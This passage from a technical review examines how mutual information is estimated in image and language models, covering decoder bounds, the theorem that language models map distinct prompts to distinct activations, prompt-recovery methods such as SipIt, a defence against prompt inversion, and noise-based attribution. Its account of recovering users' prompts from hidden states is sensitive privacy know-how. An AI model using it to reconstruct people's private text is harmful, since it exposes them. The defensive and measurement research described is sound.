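| 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

Layers with a ratio below 1 had an R² close to 1 at any depth.

R² is related to the Barber-Agakov decoder bound. Take a Gaussian decoder for patches of d values and set its variance to v, the mean squared error per value. The bound is then

I(X;T) ≥ h(X) − (d/2) log(2πe v),

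where h(X) is the differential entropy of the patches. If the values were independent Gaussians of equal variance, this would simplify to −(d/2) log(1 − R²). In the 20-dimensional Gaussian example R² is 0.632, which gives the full 10 nats.

For real patches, the entropy h(X) is unknown, and it does not cancel when comparing layers, because X is each layer's own input rather than the original image. A lower R² in a deeper layer is therefore not evidence that the layer carries less information about the image. Neighbouring patches also overlap, so a value that the decoder can't recover from one location may be recoverable from a neighbouring one.

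h(X) does cancel when two sets of weights process the same patches. Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained filters with random ones in 13 networks, the original nine plus four trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Averaged over layers, training lowered R² in ten of the 13, by as much as 0.10 in AlexNet, and never raised it by more than 0.04. Copying only the trained weights' singular vectors, which are the directions the filters respond to, onto random weights raised R² in 11 networks. Copying how often each channel is active lowered it in all 13. These opposite effects can nearly cancel, as they did in ResNet-50.

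Even on the same patches, R² and mutual information can rank two layers differently, because R² gives more weight to directions with high variance. Suppose a patch has one Gaussian coordinate with variance 100 and ten with variance 1. A layer that transmits only the large coordinate, with an error variance of 1, has an R² of 0.90 and carries 2.3 nats. A layer that transmits only the ten small ones, each with an error variance of 0.01, has an R² of 0.09 and carries 23 nats. Spiridonov and colleagues found cases of this using Gaussian patches with the covariances of four ResNet-18 layers. They added a little noise to the outputs so that they could compute the mutual information exactly. In one layer the trained filters carried 143 nats and random filters 181. In two deeper layers the trained filters also carried less information than random ones, but had a higher R² when the noise was low.

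They therefore describe R² as closer to usable information than to mutual information. R² also depends on the decoder. In layers that compress their patches, wider decoders kept raising R², but the difference between trained and random filters kept the same sign in 18 of 20 cases.

### Whether different prompts give different activations

Almost every language model with standard components gives different activations for different prompts, according to a theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They consider the activation vector at the last token of a prompt, called the last-token state, which is the only one that depends on the whole prompt. For two prompts s and s′ and weights θ, let

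g(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

be the squared distance between their last-token states. The usual components of a language model are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, tanh(θ) and tanh(2θ) are equal only at θ = 0.

It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making an attention head attend to the first position where the prompts differ. Since the vocabulary and the prompt length are finite, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that fail to separate at least one pair still has zero volume. Randomly initialized weights therefore separate every pair with probability 1. A step of gradient descent can't move a set of weights with positive volume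 into a set with zero volume, so this remains true after training.

H(X|T) is therefore zero, and I(X;T) equals H(X), the entropy of the prompt. This holds both before and after training, for the last-token state at the final layer and at every earlier layer once attention has combined the tokens. The state at an earlier position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so its mutual information with the prompt is the entropy of those tokens.

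The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. A last-token state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold at most about 45,400 nats. A random token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 carries 11.8 nats, so some prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens must share a state. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the theorem to every layer but noted that the proof does not cover clipped gradients or low-precision training updates. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary inputs, because many of their components are not. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers only token sequences.

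Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code through six language models and compared the last-token states of all pairs of prompts, about 5 billion in total. They counted any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then extended each of the ten prompts with the closest states by every possible next token. They report over 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Pairing only continuations of the same prompt would give about that many for Gemma3-1B, which has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but only 13 billion for GPT-2 Small, which has about 50,000.

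By themselves, these tests show much less than the theorem. If the states took D equally likely values, 100,000 independent draws would contain a repeat with 99% probability unless D exceeded about a billion, which corresponds to 20.8 nats. Allowing for unequal probabilities, the absence of collisions guarantees about 19 nats, a little below the general limit of 2 log N, or 23 nats. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) ran a similar check on models of DNA and also found no collisions, but notes that this does not establish that all inputs stay distinct or that anyone could recover them.

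Rounding activations can create collisions. Von Strauss found no collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. As prompts became longer, the pairs of prompts that were hardest to separate also moved closer together relative to the number of tokens in which they differed. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits instead, they saw no collisions.

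### Recovering the prompt

When different prompts produce different activations, a prompt can in principle be recovered from its activations. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt, which uses the states at every position in one layer. The state at position j depends only on the tokens up to j, so once SipIt has recovered the first j − 1 tokens, it can find the next one by running the model with different candidates until the resulting state matches the recorded one. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

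On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. With 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered all 50 ten-token prompts and tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average. Nikolaou and colleagues did not try to recover prompts from only the last-token state, which they leave to future work because it would require a search over whole prompts.

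When the experimenter knows the input distribution, exact recovery can certify far more information than a collision test. Ten of the 100 GPT-2 prompts were random token sequences. If each token was drawn uniformly from the vocabulary of about 50,000, a prompt has an entropy of 216 nats. SipIt recovered all ten, which shows with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 37% of such prompts. By Fano's inequality, which limits the remaining uncertainty when the error rate is low, H(X|T) is then at most 80 nats, so the states carry at least 136 nats. Successes on more random prompts would quickly raise this bound toward 216 nats.

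Trained decoders can also recover text. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained one on the full sequence of GPT-2 hidden states, and it reproduced 94% of the prompts exactly. When Bell added Gaussian noise in an amount suited to each unit, the same approach recovered none. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) instead searched for an input whose final-layer states matched the recorded ones, and concluded that these states are as sensitive as the text itself. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) were sometimes able to recover hidden prompts from a model's outputs, using its next-token probabilities over several steps. The model computes these probabilities from its final-layer states, so the states must carry at least as much information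 about the prompt as the probabilities do.

Bell's retrieval tests show how much a result depends on the critic. The attacker saw a noisy last-token state from the middle of the network and tried to pick the right prompt from a list. On Mistral-7B, an attacker who compared ordinary distances succeeded 7% of the time under one pattern of noise, against 93–95% under other patterns that damaged the model's predictions equally. An attacker who accounted for the shape of the noise found the right prompt every time. The second attacker's distance measure gives the logarithm of p(t|x) up to a constant, so it is the best possible critic for a layer with known noise. But even perfect success against 50,000 other prompts would show only 10.8 nats of mutual information.

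### A defence trained on a variational bound

Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, applied a variational method to the activations of Llama-2 and Mistral models. In their setting, a user's device runs the first four layers and sends the activations to a server, which could try to reconstruct the prompt. They inserted small trainable modules into those layers to hide the tokens while keeping the model's predictions accurate. They used an adversary network to try to predict each token from the activations at its position.

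They describe training the adversary as tightening an upper bound on mutual information, but a token's entropy minus the adversary's loss is the Barber-Agakov lower bound. Lowering this bound may only make the information harder for that adversary to use. This happened in their control experiment, where the modules added a small correction to the activations. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, but a newly trained one recovered over 85% of the tokens. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that such corrections leave I(X;T) unchanged, because different activations stay different.

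Their preferred modules compress the activations, for example from 4,096 numbers to 512. This must lose information if the activations are continuous, as they say, but there are only finitely many prompts, and the compression will usually keep the prompts' activations distinct, for the same reason that a language model does. Their formula for the compressed layer's capacity is consistent with this. Even with 256 numbers and only two distinguishable values for each, it allows 177 nats per token, while a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 10.4 nats. The modules did reduce the recovery of sensitive words, such as medical terms, by 15–35%, so they appear to lower usable information even if the mutual information is unchanged.

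Noorbakhsh and colleagues also claim that the information about a whole prompt can't exceed the sum of the information about its individual tokens. A counterexample is a pair of independent coin flips and an activation that records only whether they match. It carries 0.69 nats about the pair but nothing about either coin. *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025) gives a correct inequality in the opposite direction. For a sentence S with tokens x₁ to xₙ,

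I(S;T) ≥ Σ I(xᵢ;T) + H(S) − Σ H(xᵢ).

If the tokens are independent, the two entropy terms cancel and the sum is a lower bound. In ordinary text the tokens depend on one another, so adding up their values can count the same information more than once.

### Information estimates that are not variational bounds

Most other estimates for language model layers use counts, soft bins or kernels. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, followed the language model OLMo2 7B through training. They scaled each activation vector to length 1 and divided it softly among n random directions, giving closer directions a larger share. They averaged these shares over all tokens to get an overall distribution over directions, and over the tokens with each label to get a distribution for that label. To get their estimate, they subtracted the average entropy of the label distributions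 from the entropy of the overall distribution, then divided the difference by log n.

Before the division, this quantity is the mutual information between the label and a direction drawn at random with probabilities equal to the shares. The direction depends on the label only through the activations, so with unlimited data it would be a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the activations. With 10,000 texts, rare labels raise the estimate, because the distribution for a label that occurs once is estimated from a single vector.

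Conklin and colleagues report that information about the input first grew and later fell, as the information bottleneck theory predicts. But if the activations determine the prompt, their true information about the current token always equals that token's entropy. The fall is therefore a change in geometry, as in the small tanh networks. Relative to the overall spread, the activations for a given label point in less distinctive directions. The measure may still be useful, since a version with human preferences as the labels had a correlation of 0.76 with benchmark performance across 47 language models.

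Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, measure the mutual information between a model's activations at each step of reasoning about a mathematics problem and its activations when it reads the correct answer. The mutual information peaks at 0.5–5% of the steps, often on words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". Preventing the model from producing these words clearly reduced its accuracy, while suppressing the same number of random words had little effect.

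They calculate the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of whether pairs that are similar in one variable are also similar in the other. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only for independent variables, but its size does not track mutual information. If T is an exact copy of X, X has M equally likely values, and the kernel is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, then HSIC is 1/M − 1/M². As M increases from 2 to 1,000, HSIC falls from 0.25 to about 0.001, while mutual information rises from 0.69 to 6.9 nats. The peaks therefore show a change in a kind of dependence on the answer, but they don't measure I(X;T).

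*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of Llama 3.2-1B's states from binary codes. The entropy grew with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, and it was higher in deeper layers. Entropy can increase with depth at a single position without violating the data processing inequality, because attention brings in information from other positions. The paper attributes the levelling off to a fixed capacity in each layer. The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues rules out such a limit in exact arithmetic, so the levelling off may instead reflect the limits of the codes.

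Two other studies measure information between parts of a model. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) converts groups of hidden states into discrete codes and counts how often the codes occur together. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) applies the same counting to the choices of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Those choices are already discrete, so counting them requires no binning.

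| Study | Variables | Estimator | Data | Variational bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noorbakhsh and colleagues | a token and the activations at its position | trained token classifier | medical, legal and airline texts | yes, a lower bound |
| Conklin and colleagues | token labels and the direction of the activations | soft bins | 10,000 web texts | no |
| Qian and colleagues | activations at a reasoning step and for the answer | HSIC | 12,000 mathematics problems | no |
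| *Binary Autoencoder* | activations only (entropy) | binary codes | 262,144 sentences | no |
| *Expert Selections* | choices of subnetworks in two layers | counting | token positions in 24 layers | no |

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) estimates how much information a summary written by one language model gives another model about the original text. Here z is the summary instead of a layer's activations. This makes the problem easier because a language model assigns a probability to every summary it might write, so p(z|x) is known, as it is for a layer with known noise.

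### Adding noise to find which parts of an input matter

Known noise also makes it possible to limit how much each region of an image contributes to a network's decision. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, insert noise at one layer of a trained image network and leave its weights unchanged. For each activation T they choose a number λ between 0 and 1 and pass on

Z = λT + (1 − λ)ε,

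where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance that T has across images. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 noise replaces it completely.

To measure what gets through, they calculate the KL divergence between the distribution of Z for this image and that of pure noise. For an activation that is t standard deviations from its mean, this is

½[λ²t² + (1 − λ)² − 1] − log(1 − λ).

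With t = 1, the result is 0 nats at λ = 0, 0.44 at λ = 0.5 and 2.2 at λ = 0.9. The average of this result over images is the rate, an upper bound on the information that Z carries. The bound can be loose because it treats the activations as independent. If 100 channels carried the same feature, the bound would count that feature 100 times.

Schulz and colleagues choose the values of λ for each image by minimising the classification loss plus β times the total rate. Adding up the rates at each location gives a heatmap. In one photograph of monkeys, the rate reached 2.1 nats per pixel on the faces and was almost zero on a tree.

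A region that scores zero is guaranteed to be unnecessary for the network's decision, but the network may still use it when there is no noise, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge. If a photograph shows two similar dogs, the method may keep one and discard the other, because either is enough to identify the class. The scores also depend on β. A larger β removes more information, and a high enough value removes all of it, so the network no longer classifies the image correctly.

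Tests of the heatmaps check which regions rank highest, but not whether the values in nats are right. Schulz and colleagues used 11,849 photographs in which the main object filled less than a third of the image. For each photograph, they counted the pixels in the box around the object, selected the same number of highest-scoring pixels, and measured how many of those were inside the box. With ResNet-50, 62% were inside, compared with 47% for the best earlier method and 17% for random scores.

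Later methods apply the same idea to CLIP, a model that compares images with captions. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) argues that random noise makes the explanations vary and that changing β can produce completely different ones. *TIB* (2026) adds noise at the ninth layer of both the image and the text encoder, and adjusts its strength for each input. The rate is guaranteed to be an upper bound on mutual information only if the reference distribution is the same for every input, so the guarantee would fail if the reference changed with the noise. By the ninth layer, attention has mixed information from different words in the caption, so the score for one position covers more than the word there.

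*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) distinguishes these methods from ones that include the noise during training. When training includes the noise, the measurement describes the same noisy network that learned the task, as it does for noisy networks in general.

### What InfoNCE can show about a 100-token prompt

Suppose a 100-token prompt carries about 300 nats, or 3 nats per token. A language model's loss gives only an upper estimate of this entropy, and *Know Your Limits* (2025) notes that models that compress text better also estimate its entropy more accurately. A better model might therefore give a lower figure, but not enough to affect what follows.

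An InfoNCE estimate with 4,096 candidates can't exceed log 4,096, or 8.3 nats, which is less than 3% of the total. Reaching 300 nats would take e³⁰⁰ candidates, a number with 131 digits. The table gives the best possible InfoNCE values for layers that retain different amounts of information, assuming each layer retains an exact copy of a variable whose values are equally likely.

| Information retained (nats) | Best InfoNCE value with 4,096 candidates |
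|---|---|
| 5 | 4.98 |
| 8 | 7.58 |
| 15 | 8.32 |
| 300 | 8.32 |

The last two values differ by less than 0.001 nats. A layer that kept the equivalent of five tokens would give almost the same value as one that kept the entire prompt, because a few tokens are usually enough to pick one random prompt out of 4,096. Using a million candidates would raise the ceiling only to 13.8 nats.

Narrower questions can involve less information than this ceiling. The class of an image carries at most 6.9 nats if there are 1,000 classes. A token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 10.8 nats, which exceeds the ceiling, but restricting the choice to 1,000 words reduces this to at most 6.9. A researcher could also write 64 versions of a prompt that differ only in the city they mention. The city carries 4.16 nats, of which InfoNCE with 4,096 candidates could measure up to 4.15. For a list this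 short, it is simpler to train a decoder to choose among all 64 cities, since their entropy is known.

In a layer that keeps all 64 prompts distinct, a lower estimate means only that the critic or decoder did not extract some of the information about the city. Comparing layers can therefore show which ones make the city easy to decode or, if noise is added, which ones preserve information about it under small disturbances.

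Narrow questions can also add up to a large total. By the chain rule, the information about the whole prompt is the sum of the information that each token adds once the earlier ones are known:

I(X;T) = Σ I(xⱼ;T | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁).

At about 3 nats per token, every term is below the ceiling of 8.3 nats. The wrong candidates for each token would have to be drawn from the true distribution given the earlier tokens, which is possible if a language model with known probabilities generated the prompts. A decoder that predicts the prompt one token at a time covers the same 100 questions without lists of candidates.
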